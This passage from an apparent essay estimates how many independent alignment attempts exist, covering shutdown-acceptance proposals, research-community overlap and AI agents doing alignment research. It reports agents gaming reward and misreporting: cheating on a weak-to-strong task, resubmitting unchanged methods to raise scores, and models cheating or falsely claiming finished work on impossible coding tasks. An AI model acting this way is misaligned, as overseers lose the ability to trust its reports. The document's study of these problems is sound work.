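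However, the figure of 1.8 is much too low to take literally. Two rows filled in by coin toss agree in about half the columns, so even unrelated techniques would get a similarity of about 0.5. Seven such rows would give a figure of about 1.75 under the formula, and thousands would not raise it far above 2. The average similarity between different techniques in the real table is 0.48, so on this measure they are no more alike than rows filled in at random.

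The similarity formula also can't detect the groups that Dung and Mai found, because the average similarity depends only on how many techniques have each answer in each column. Shuffling the answers within every column could destroy all the groups, and the formula would still give 1.8.

The eigenvalue formula can detect groups, but chance matches lower its result as well. One way to remove them is to rescale the matrix so that agreeing in every column counts as 1, agreeing in half of them as 0, and agreeing in none as −1. The eigenvalue formula then gives about 2.5 for the real table and about 4 for a typical table with shuffled columns. So the techniques do overlap more than chance would produce. (The similarity formula breaks down on the rescaled matrix. The average similarity becomes slightly negative, and the formula counts almost nine techniques out of seven.)

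The matrix is consistent with two or three independent attempts. The three cheap techniques are nearly identical, and debate is fairly close to them. Iterated amplification resembles both Scientist AI and representation engineering, which resemble each other less.

Even this answer depends on Dung and Mai's choice of columns. They distinguish general failure conditions, which could affect many kinds of technique, from specific ones, which affect only a few similar techniques. Debate, for instance, could fail if it is no easier to persuade a judge of a truth than of a falsehood. Dung and Mai leave specific conditions out of the table because general ones are more dangerous for a set of safeguards. A count of attempts based on the table would therefore treat the techniques as more alike than they are. For example, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical rows, although an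 experiment could refute one without refuting the other.

The effective number also depends on which techniques are chosen as rows. Dung and Mai chose a few influential examples of methods that make a system safe through training and design, and left out monitoring and safety tests. Only one of their techniques changes the system's design from the start. A list with more such techniques and fewer variants of feedback could have a higher effective number, even if the research being done were the same.

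### Five ways to make an agent accept shutdown

Unlike the seven techniques, proposals for agents that accept shutdown often share a mathematical framework, and a table can show how much of their overlap comes from it. Dung and Mai mention one such proposal, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, as a design developers could keep in reserve in case AIs begin to resist shutdown.

Five proposals are enough to show the effect. The oldest makes the agent indifferent to shutdown, and *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2015) analyses it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that is unsure what its user wants. If the user reaches for the switch, the robot has evidence that its plan is bad, and so a reason to allow the shutdown. *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes an agent whose only final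 goal is to be shut down, so that people can offer shutdown in return for useful work.

The agent in Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. It therefore has no preference between being shut down early and being shut down late, and no reason to give anything up to change the timing. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi gives an agent several separate utility functions, weighted so that deferring to people and keeping the off switch working always outweigh the agent's task.

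The first two columns cover the formalism. An agent has complete preferences if, for any two outcomes, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent, meaning that any small improvement to one would make the agent prefer it. The third column records whether the design makes shutdown, or obedience to it, a separate part of the agent's goals. The fourth records whether the design depends on the agent's uncertainty about what people want.

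| Proposal | Expected-utility maximisation | Complete preferences | Special term for shutdown | Uncertainty about human goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference (2015) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Off-switch game (2017) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shutdown-seeking AI (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Incomplete preferences (2025) | Partly | No | No | No |
| Separate utility functions (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

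Four of the five proposals do not rely on uncertainty about human goals, and two do not use a special term for shutdown. Only Thornley's drops the assumption that preferences are complete, and none drops expected utility entirely. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, his agent still maximises expected utility but ignores how likely it is to run for a longer or shorter time. Goldstein and Robinson argue mostly in words, but an agent that wants only to be shut down maximises expected utility, with a utility of 1 for shutdown and 0 for anything else.

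If "partly" counts as half a match, the similarity formula gives about 1.5 effective proposals out of five, and the eigenvalue formula gives about 1.8. As before, chance matches make both numbers too low. The table is also too coarse, because it gives three of the proposals identical rows. An agent that is indifferent to shutdown is almost the opposite of one whose only goal is to be shut down. An objection to the second, such as that it might cause trouble in order to be shut down, need not apply to the first. Adding a column for whether the agent wants to be shut down would separate them, but the similarity formula would still give 1.5, and the eigenvalue formula would rise only to 1.9.

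The first two columns are not independent. An agent that maximises expected utility over all outcomes automatically has complete preferences, because utilities are numbers and any two numbers can be compared. Counting both columns therefore counts the same formalism twice. Someone could make the proposals look more alike by adding other consequences of expected-utility theory as columns, since each would repeat the same pattern.

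Whether this shared formalism should count as overlap depends on a dispute in decision theory. Defenders of complete preferences argue that an agent without them can be led into a loss. It might trade option A for option B because it has no preference between them, and then trade B for a slightly worse version of A. If it follows that any sufficiently capable agent will come to have complete preferences, then every workable design must have them, and sharing them is no more a mistake than it is for climate models to share the equations of fluid flow. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid the loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. If he is right, designers can choose whether to give an agent complete preferences, and four of these five proposals reflect the same choice.

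In that case, refuting the four would mainly be evidence against agents with complete preferences. It would be very weak evidence about a system like Scientist AI, which is not supposed to have goals that shutdown could frustrate. Scientist AI would have "no" in all four columns of this table and match Thornley's proposal in 3.5 of them, but the two share little beyond the assumptions they reject. A table that lists only the assumptions of the dominant formalism will make all of that formalism's rivals look alike, and so undercount the attempts that differ most from the rest.

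## Shared authors, mentors and institutions

To fill in a table of assumptions, somebody has to read every proposal and judge what it depends on. It takes much less judgment to find out who wrote each proposal, who taught the authors and who paid them. If people who work together tend to make the same assumptions, these connections are a rough guide to which attempts will fail together.

### How assumptions spread

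Adam Shimi, then a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, argued in 2022 that people pick up assumptions from their mentors. Almost every programme for new alignment theorists relied on established researchers to teach them. Shimi saw many benefits in this, but thought newcomers also absorbed their mentor's picture of the problem and then found it hard to explore a very different approach. In his view, John Wentworth tackles alignment like a statistical physicist and Paul Christiano like a theoretical computer scientist, so their students would probably start with different assumptions.

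Introductory texts can have the same effect on people who never meet. Newcomers often read that alignment has two parts, "outer alignment" (training a system on the right objective) and "inner alignment" (making sure the system adopts that objective). According to *7 traps that we think new alignment researchers often fall into*, an advice post on a forum, they then set out to solve these two problems without realising that the division is only one possible model.

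*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, identifies four ways ideas develop and spread in AI safety: career advice and web forums, forecasts, research papers, and prize competitions. The contest on eliciting latent knowledge combined a research paper with a prize competition, since the entrants all worked from the same report. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre where Ahmed presented this research, describes the community's members as spread across tech companies, universities and policy organisations. Researchers at ten different institutions may therefore have learned the field from the same few websites.

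People who change jobs take their assumptions with them, and funders influence which assumptions anyone tests. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, one donor, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), dominated the field's funding until government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The dataset's compiler thinks donors lost interest in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, once it became clear that strong AI would probably come from large neural networks. If a few donors change their minds, a type of approach can be left with few further attempts, whatever researchers believe.

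Most of these connections leave some record, but the records are incomplete.

| Connection | Where to look | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Co-authorship | Names on papers | Strangers who use the same formalism, and co-authors who disagree about it |
| Mentorship | Programme websites, acknowledgements | Informal advice, and students who reject their mentor's approach |
| Hiring | Affiliations on papers | What people learned in earlier jobs |
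| Funding | Published grants | Research that companies pay for themselves |
| Reading | Reference lists | Texts that everyone has read and nobody cites |

The gap in the funding records is large for interpretability. In the genealogy, the field receives about 37 times the scientific attention that its roughly $1 million in grants would predict, probably because AI companies do much of this work in-house.

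If each author counts as a family, the family-share formula gives an effective number of about 2.6 for the twelve invented papers on shutdown. But this count doesn't account for the assumption that all twelve papers share, or for the second author having had two separate ideas.

Some counts of research approaches already take social connections into account. The *Methodology* page of a 2025 review of alignment research explains that an "agenda" may be a set of projects with similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". A count of agendas is therefore partly a count of social groups, so reducing it for shared authors may correct for the same overlap twice.

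### Shared authors and replication

Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, tested whether social overlap affects replication in biomedicine. They collected 51,292 published claims that a drug increases or decreases the activity of a human gene, and compared each claim with results from a large programme in which robots tested thousands of compounds on cells. They counted a claim as replicated if the robots' results went in the same direction, which would happen about half the time by chance.

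To study overlap, they used 2,493 claims that several papers supported and that had a consistent effect in the robots' experiments. For each pair of papers about a claim, they divided the number of shared authors by the total number of different authors. For example, if one paper has three authors, another has four, and two people worked on both, the overlap is 2/5. A claim's social independence is 1 minus the average overlap. They calculated the independence of methods and of cited references in the same way. They also measured centralisation, which is high when a few people wrote most of the papers about a claim.

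| Feature of the papers behind a claim | Odds ratio for replication | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent authors | 6.3 | 4.1 to 9.8 |
| Independent methods | 6.3 | 3.4 to 11.5 |
| Independent references | 5.5 | 2.6 to 11.8 |
| Centralisation | 0.36 | 0.27 to 0.48 |

Each odds ratio compares the highest value in the sample with the lowest. With an odds ratio of 6.3, if a claim from the most overlapping teams had a 50% chance of replicating, a claim from the most independent teams would have a chance of about 86%.

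These four effects overlap. When Danchev and colleagues put all their measures into one model, centralisation and the amount of support in the literature largely accounted for the effects of the others. Teams that share authors also tend to share methods and reading, so scoring alignment proposals on all three would probably count much of what the teams have in common three times.

Papers with an author in common agreed about the direction of an effect in 98.9% of 2,514 pairs, compared with 88.9% of 20,846 pairs without one. Disagreement was ten times as common when the papers had no author in common. A claim with wide support from only a centralised community had about the same predicted chance of replicating as a claim from a single paper, so for predicting replication, all the papers supporting it counted as about one.

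The study is observational, so it can't show that independence caused the better results. Separate teams may be drawn to claims that already look solid, and a real effect is easier for a second laboratory to find. Danchev and colleagues adjusted for how much each effect varied between experimental conditions, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't eliminate it.

It is also a study of positive findings about genes, and its odds ratios can't be used to estimate a correlation for alignment proposals. In a list of failed proposals, the closest counterpart to a finding may be a refutation. If so, overlap among critics matters as well as overlap among proposers. One organisation judged all 197 entries in the contest on eliciting latent knowledge, so a mistake in its standards could have affected every verdict.

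Shared errors can also arise without social overlap. Climate models from the same centre tended to have similar errors, but separately written programs also failed on the same inputs, even though the programmers had not discussed their work.

### Maps of the alignment community

Alignment proposals rarely include an experimental result that someone could use to repeat this test, but several groups have mapped who works with whom. An early map, *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), found a fast-growing field with several subfields emerging in parallel. Newer, more detailed maps differ on how concentrated the field is, largely because they include different papers.

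*What holds AI safety together* covers 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. More than 95% of the authors belong to one network, in which a chain of co-authors connects any two people. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers, but they mostly worked internally, and universities were more central to the network. A small group of people with several affiliations, often because they had moved between academia and industry, held the network together.

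Groups in the same network can still hold different assumptions. The papers have at least nine authors each on average, and a single joint paper is enough to connect two otherwise unrelated groups. The map is better evidence that ideas could spread easily than that they did.

The map's compilers also chose its papers by hand, using forums, reading lists, a syllabus and a textbook, because they wanted the papers that people in the field regard as its canon. A commenter objected that MATS alone, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established researchers, had contributed to about 185 papers. Such programmes borrow mentors from other institutions, and the compilers acknowledged that fellows may list their university as their affiliation. The map could therefore miss much of the mentorship that Shimi considered important.

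ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, 150 times as many as the narrow map, because it used a broader definition that included topics such as algorithmic fairness and data poisoning. The largest producers included Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford. The narrow map is more useful for judging whether twelve shutdown proposals are independent, since most of the 30,000 articles are not attempts at anything similar.

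The measured concentration of research also depends on which authors a study counts. *Whose fairness?* (2026) measured how unevenly papers on AI bias, a neighbouring field, are spread across institutions, with 0 meaning perfectly evenly. The figure was 0.59 when the study counted every author's institution, but 0.39 when it counted only the first author's. Large companies such as Google often took part in projects that universities led. If first authors usually choose the central idea, the lower figure is a better guide to how many institutions the ideas came from.

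Counting organisations can also exaggerate variety. The genealogy records 24 new organisations in 2024, more than in any other year, and lists six that specialise in interpretability. These six are separate employers, but they all rely on the assumption that people can learn something useful from the internals of advanced models.

AI ethics, which deals mostly with present harms such as bias, may be a source of more independent work. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed 6,442 safety and ethics papers by 20,690 authors at twelve conferences. They classified authors by the keywords in their papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The most connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields. When they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure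 was still 53%, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors, which is common in science.

The division is also less sharp than it looks from the 83.1% figure. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% matched keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also acknowledge that co-authorship does not measure influence through reading. Safety researchers who study interpretability and ethics researchers who study transparency, for example, are both trying to understand opaque models.

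Safety and ethics researchers also seem to rarely read each other's work. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,780 safety papers and 1,775 ethics papers, and used a language model to rate how far each paper engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. This is stronger evidence of separate thinking than the co-authorship figures, but much of the separation exists because the two fields work on different problems. An ethics paper on biased hiring software, for example, is not an independent attempt to make an agent accept shutdown.

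Maps based on topics have a similar weakness. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) grouped papers on language technology both by hand and by computer. The computer found ten clusters, which only partly matched the hand-assigned labels. The study then merged the clusters into seven broader categories. Neither number shows how many independent approaches there are, because two papers on safety training can rely on opposite assumptions, and a paper on safety can use the same method as one on culture.

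### An incubator for different approaches

Shimi tried to create more variety by running Refine, a three-month programme at Conjecture that began in August 2022. Its five participants were supposed to develop alignment agendas radically different from the existing ones. He mentored them himself, as a generalist, to avoid passing on the assumptions of established researchers. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on ways of thinking about alignment, then ten weeks producing ideas, getting feedback and writing.

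In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi judged that none of the five had met the target. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. A third was still developing an idea, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

Shimi put much of the blame on recruitment. He had advertised on the websites and chat groups of effective altruists and rationalists, communities that many alignment researchers already came from. The applicants were alike in many ways, and he thought he could never have found a linguist or a sociologist this way. He had also wanted people who could work alone, generate their own ideas, learn from mistakes and start immediately, but each participant had room to improve in at least one of these areas.

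The third problem was the programme itself. The group had mostly discussed two of Shimi's own concepts and given feedback on ideas. He concluded that it should have started with a survey of current research and exercises in finding flaws. That might have improved the proposals, but the survey could also have taught the participants the assumptions he wanted them to avoid. And if one mentor teaches five people his own concepts, they may come to depend more on him even as they rely less on established researchers.

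Refine is weak evidence about whether such a programme can work. It had one cohort and no comparison group, and its organiser judged the results himself, a few weeks after it ended. Even if a programme like this succeeded with one participant in five on average, a group of five would have no successes about a third of the time. Three months is also a short time to develop a new research agenda. The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and Shimi expected most or all of the participants to make useful contributions. He planned no second cohort, partly because he had come to doubt the programme's aim. He thought that training people to find new directions left the hardest question, what a solution requires, to somebody else.

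### What independence costs

Shared training has advantages that a count of independent attempts doesn't measure. Danchev and colleagues acknowledge that repeated collaborations are more productive than new ones, and that projects by people who have worked together before are more likely to get funding and to finish. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see value in letting separate communities pursue "parallel, independent lines of inquiry", but warn that researchers who ignore each other's fields rediscover each other's ideas. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that AI safety researchers, by building their own intellectual ecosystem, escaped academia's baggage and perhaps lost some of its strengths.

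Outsiders can make mistakes that insiders have learned to avoid. A commenter on the list of traps for new researchers welcomed newcomers with successful careers in other fields, but expected some of them to think that alignment researchers only need to understand the newcomers' favourite subject as well as the newcomers do.

An invented example illustrates how much quality is worth giving up for independence. Suppose the problem is solvable, and a group of researchers who trained together all rely on one assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each of their attempts has an independent 20% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each attempt therefore has a 10% chance overall. A group of outsiders who don't rely on the assumption make fully independent attempts, each with only a 3% chance. The table gives the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

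| Number of attempts | All by the trained group | All by outsiders | Half by each | Success rate at which outsiders would match the trained group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 11% | 23% | 8.4% |
| 10 | 45% | 26% | 43% | 5.7% |
| 30 | 50% | 60% | 67% | 2.3% |

With four or ten attempts, the trained group does better, because each of its attempts is more than three times as likely to work. But its chance of success can't exceed 50%, however many attempts it makes, because the shared assumption may be false. With thirty attempts the outsiders do better, and a mixture does better still. A field that can make only a few serious attempts may reasonably train everyone in the best available approach, but a large field would waste effort by doing so.

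The same trade-off affects how strongly failures suggest that a problem is unsolvable. If the problem is solvable, ten attempts would all fail 55% of the time for the trained group and 74% of the time for the outsiders. Ten failures by the outsiders would therefore be weaker evidence that the problem is unsolvable, even though their attempts were independent. With thirty attempts each, the figures are 50% and 40%, so the outsiders' failures would be the stronger evidence.

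The example also assumes the outsiders are independent of each other, which is doubtful. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*, Wentworth (2022) guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI. If three quarters of the outsiders' attempts belonged to that one family and the rest were all different, the family-share formula would give an effective number below 1.8, no matter how many outsiders took part.

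Wentworth's figure is a guess about people's first ideas, few of which become attempts. He also groups together quite different proposals, such as using one AI to interpret another's internals and using one to criticise another's plans. Not everyone thinks the general idea is bad, since debate and iterated amplification both use AIs to help people supervise other AIs. But he has a point that people who have never heard of each other may all try the most obvious idea. Someone who knows the field is more likely to recognise that idea and try something else. If so, training would make the attempts more varied as well as better.

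## Attempts made by AI agents

AI agents now do some alignment research. An agent is a language model that can use tools, so it can read papers, write and run code, and use the results to decide what to try next. A developer can start many copies of one agent, and each copy may produce dozens of attempts in a few days. A list of failed attempts can therefore grow quickly without containing any new ideas.

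### Why copies repeat each other

A language model chooses each next word at random, with probabilities that depend on its weights and the text so far. Copies of one model have the same weights, so copies given the same prompt draw from the same probabilities. If one copy is likely to propose an idea, other copies will probably propose it too.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute expect AI research to be more correlated than human research because agents share weights and training data. Agents sometimes also share a reward model, which scores their answers during training, and they inherit its biases. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers by one agent that all find evidence that the next model has no hidden goals, but rely on the same theory of how models behave.

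They also warn that a group of results can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated. Suppose two attempts each have an even chance of failing, independently, and a third fails whenever exactly one of the first two fails, and otherwise succeeds. Any two attempts are then independent, but their results determine the third. An effective number calculated from pairwise correlations would be three, although the attempts provide only two independent results.

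Agents that work as a team also read each other's notes. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found that discussion between agents narrowed the range of their ideas. The paper attributes this more to how the agents interacted than to any weakness of the models. Groups in which some agents had authority produced less varied ideas than groups of mostly junior agents.

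Copies of an agent that never communicate can still end up with different approaches. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran one agent eight separate times on the same programming problem. The runs' best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100. The researchers repeatedly asked a language model which of two submitted programs was closer in approach to a third, and drew a map from the answers. Programs from a single run mostly stayed in one region of the map, but the eight runs occupied five regions. The number of regions is set by whoever uses the mapping method, so five should not be taken as an exact count. But the map suggests that a hundred submissions from one run may be refinements of one approach, and that starting again adds more variety than continuing.

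An agent's own notes may be part of the reason. When Cai and colleagues periodically cleared the agent's chat history but kept its files, its average score on eleven tasks rose from 0.45 to 0.55 on a 0-to-1 scale.

### Nine agents on one problem

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has tested whether copies of Claude can do alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave them the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model has to train a stronger one. These two models had to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The weak model had about 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one about 4 billion.

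The score is the share of the performance gap recovered. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers. For example, if the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% with correct answers, a method that gets it to 75% recovers 15 of the 20 points and scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. They used 800 hours of agent time, at a total cost of about $18,000.

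Each of those nine agents started with a different, deliberately vague research direction, such as trying interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. A second team of nine started without assigned directions. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), these agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored a little under 0.69, almost three times the human score.

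To measure variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering, combining several models, and self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. At each step they calculated the Shannon entropy of the families the agents were working on. The entropy soon collapsed when agents had no assigned directions, as they concentrated on a few families such as self-training, but it didn't collapse when they were assigned different directions.

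Wen and colleagues show the entropy only in a graph, so the exact effective number can't be calculated. It could be at most nine, because there were nine agents. Even nine agents choosing at random among eleven equally popular families would cover only about six on average.

Each condition had one team, so luck may explain part of the difference in scores. The agents also shared a forum and each other's code, which makes it hard to tell whether they converged because they had the same weights or because they read the same posts. A smaller test points to the weights. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any agent had results to share, the pool was also heavily skewed towards self-training. More rounds of sampling and debate reduced the skew but did not remove it.

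### Ten problems and 1,601 methods

In a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents work on ten known faults of language models, including deception, flattery and a tendency to seek power. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small model. The copies shared a survey of earlier research, a forum and a leaderboard. In total, the agents proposed 1,601 methods, about 160 for each fault.

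Nearly all the methods for a given fault used the same kind of training, which Chen and colleagues call a monoculture. For flattery, 98% trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. If each kind of training is a family, the family-share formula gives an effective number of about 1.04 for flattery and 1.1 for power seeking.

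These numbers depend on how finely one divides the methods. In the flattery run, 74% of the methods also used activation steering, which directly adjusts a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Dividing the methods by whether they used steering would raise the effective number to about 1.6. At least 26 submissions weren't new by any standard, because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping random variation would raise its score.

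Some of the convergence was a sensible response to results. On two faults, the agents switched from imitation to preference optimisation about halfway through, once the latter scored better. Chen and colleagues attribute the agents' initial choice of method mostly to the dominant literature on each fault. If they are right, human researchers who read the same papers might have converged too.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether different starting ideas would keep a team's methods varied. The alignment problem in this test was a model giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. In seven runs, each of the five agents started with a different human idea. In another seven, all five shared one human idea, and in the last seven they started with none. Chen and colleagues had Claude sort the methods into eight families, and they calculated the entropy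 in bits over eleven consecutive methods at a time. The effective number of families is 2 raised to the power of this entropy.

| Stage of the run | Entropy in bits | Effective number of families |
|---|---|---|
| Start, five different human ideas | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Start, one shared human idea | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Second half, all types of team | about 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Maximum, all eight families used equally | 3 | 8 |

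The advantage of the varied start disappeared within about 20 methods. An entropy of 0.4 bits is roughly equivalent to ten of eleven methods belonging to the same family. The jailbreak teams, however, tried an unusually narrow range of methods. In the main runs on the ten faults, the entropy averaged about half its maximum, or around three effective families out of seven to ten. On three of the faults, the agents kept exploring until the end.

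The varied start did not improve the final score in this test either, though it helped a great deal in the study by Wen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues did seven runs of each type instead of one, so their result is less likely to be due to chance, but it covers only one fault. Their agents also started with a detailed survey of known methods, which may have had the same effect as assigning directions.

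To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours per idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the researchers chose. However, the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 tries, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

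The agents' ideas were sometimes very similar to the human ones. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were at their core the same: train the model to give the same answer when a user pressures it to lie as it gives without pressure. AI judges rated the novelty of each idea from 1 to 100. The winning agent methods scored 39 for flattery and 42 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. When Chen and colleagues allowed only proposals that a judge found surprising enough, the winning methods' scores rose to 64 and 66. So the agents could produce less obvious ideas, but usually didn't unless they were required to.

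These ratings compare each idea with earlier research, not with the other ideas in its group. Thirty near-copies of one surprising idea would all get high marks. The study therefore doesn't show whether 28 people produce more variety than 28 copies of Claude.

### Different models, similar ideas

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), by Si and colleagues, provides an early measurement of repetition. They had a language model generate 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics, and counted an idea as a duplicate if it scored above 0.8 on a standard measure of text similarity to any earlier idea. Only 200 of the 4,000 were not duplicates. New ideas also became rarer as the model generated more, so another 4,000 would have added few.

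Experts in the same study rated the machine's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, explains how both results can hold. A novelty score measures one idea at a time, so a thousand ideas could each be new to the literature and still follow a handful of templates.

Using models from several developers makes AI-generated ideas more varied, but still less varied than human papers. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, analysed 219,655 ideas that five models generated with five different agent designs. They measured the average distance in meaning between two ideas in the same research area. It was 0.554 for the machine ideas and 0.599 for human papers. Between ideas from different models it was 0.570, so switching models closed only about a third of the gap. GPT-5.4 had the narrowest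 range and was the only one of the five that was not a fairly small open model. Mathematics was the only one of twelve fields where machine ideas were not more concentrated than human papers.

The difference from human papers is not large. If similarity is 1 minus distance, the similarity formula gives at most about 2.2 effective ideas per area for AI systems and 2.5 for people. Both numbers are too low, because any two texts about the same research area score as fairly similar. Average distance was also one of the weaker measures in the comparison by Su and colleagues. *IdeaTaste* (2026) likewise found that agents vary less than human communities, more so in what they propose than in what they cite. This suggests that giving each agent different papers to read would not be enough to close the gap.

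Other researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes, which bears more directly on whether attempts fail together. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and compared repeated answers from one model with answers from different models. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models judged whether software packages were relevant to cryptography.

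| Answers compared | Number | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small model, repeated estimates | 30 | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Different small models, estimates | 30 | 0.59 | 1.65 |
| Different models, judgments of software | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, forecasts | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Human forecasters | 3 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 1.9 to 2.5 |

Replacing thirty answers from one small model with answers from different models raises the effective number only from 1.1 to 1.65. The figure for software judgments is probably too low because it is based on answers rather than errors, as is the figure for the *Time* magazine forecasters.

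Using several models may add less variety as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models with the same developer or the same basic design. Pairs of more accurate models also had more correlated errors, even after accounting for those factors.

Part of this correlation comes from the questions, just as some inputs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were hard for most of the programmers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by estimating, for each question, how often other models choose the same wrong answer. Two models count as unusually alike only if they agree on wrong answers more often than that. But according to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Jiang and colleagues found in 2025 that different models also give strikingly similar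 responses to open-ended prompts, which have no correct answer, and called the effect an "Artificial Hivemind".

None of these studies measured whether different models' failures on an unsolved problem are correlated. The correlations in the table are for forecasting errors and may not apply to failed proposals. They are still a reason not to count a failure by Claude and a failure by GPT as two independent tests.

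### What failures and successes can establish

If a model would propose a particular solution once in 10,000 runs, a thousand runs would miss it about 90% of the time. More runs would not help if the model would never propose it. Thousands of failures by one model may therefore test only one way of thinking about the problem, and they provide little evidence about approaches the model rarely or never suggests.

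Agents' attempts can also fail for the same reason because of how researchers test them. In the August study, each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, so the agents rarely proposed reinforcement learning, which usually needs longer. Wen and colleagues report that reinforcement learning mostly failed in their experiment because the models they trained were too small, and that it might work on more capable models. A list of these failures would look like evidence against reinforcement learning, even though the limit was the size of the experiment.

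But these agents log every method they try and its result, including the failures that are missing from the record of human attempts. Someone counting distinct attempts can therefore sort the whole list.

Correlation between attempts matters much less for successes, because one success shows that a problem is solvable however similar the attempts were. The open mathematical problems that AI systems have solved are an example. One team of very similar agents showed that weak-to-strong supervision had not nearly reached its limit on that task at the human score of 0.23. Wen and colleagues write that the agents even succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

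The requirements in this case were narrow, though. The best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on computer code. But when the researchers tried one of the leading methods on a much larger Claude model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it told the strong model to choose that answer without learning from the weak model. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected.

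Success on one test may not carry over even to other tests of the same fault. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on one test of whether a model follows malicious instructions hidden in text, the team's best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score. On two similar tests, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other.

Both Anthropic studies also depended on automatic scores. Anthropic calls weak-to-strong supervision "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective measure of success. The title of the other version of the August paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), reflects this limit, and the paper gives eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a task that is hard to supervise.

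Without an automatic score, somebody has to judge whether a claimed success is real. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch, because people trained the agents by rewarding work that looked correct. They cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29%. An agent may therefore report a solution to an alignment problem that has none, so its report doesn't show that the problem is solvable until someone has checked it.

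Using more agents as judges brings the correlation back. In a game like the one the Alignment Research Center used for eliciting latent knowledge, copies of one model could play both the builder and the breaker. The breaker would then tend to overlook the same types of flaw as the builder, so a bad proposal could survive thousands of rounds.

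## How far correlated failure should lower confidence

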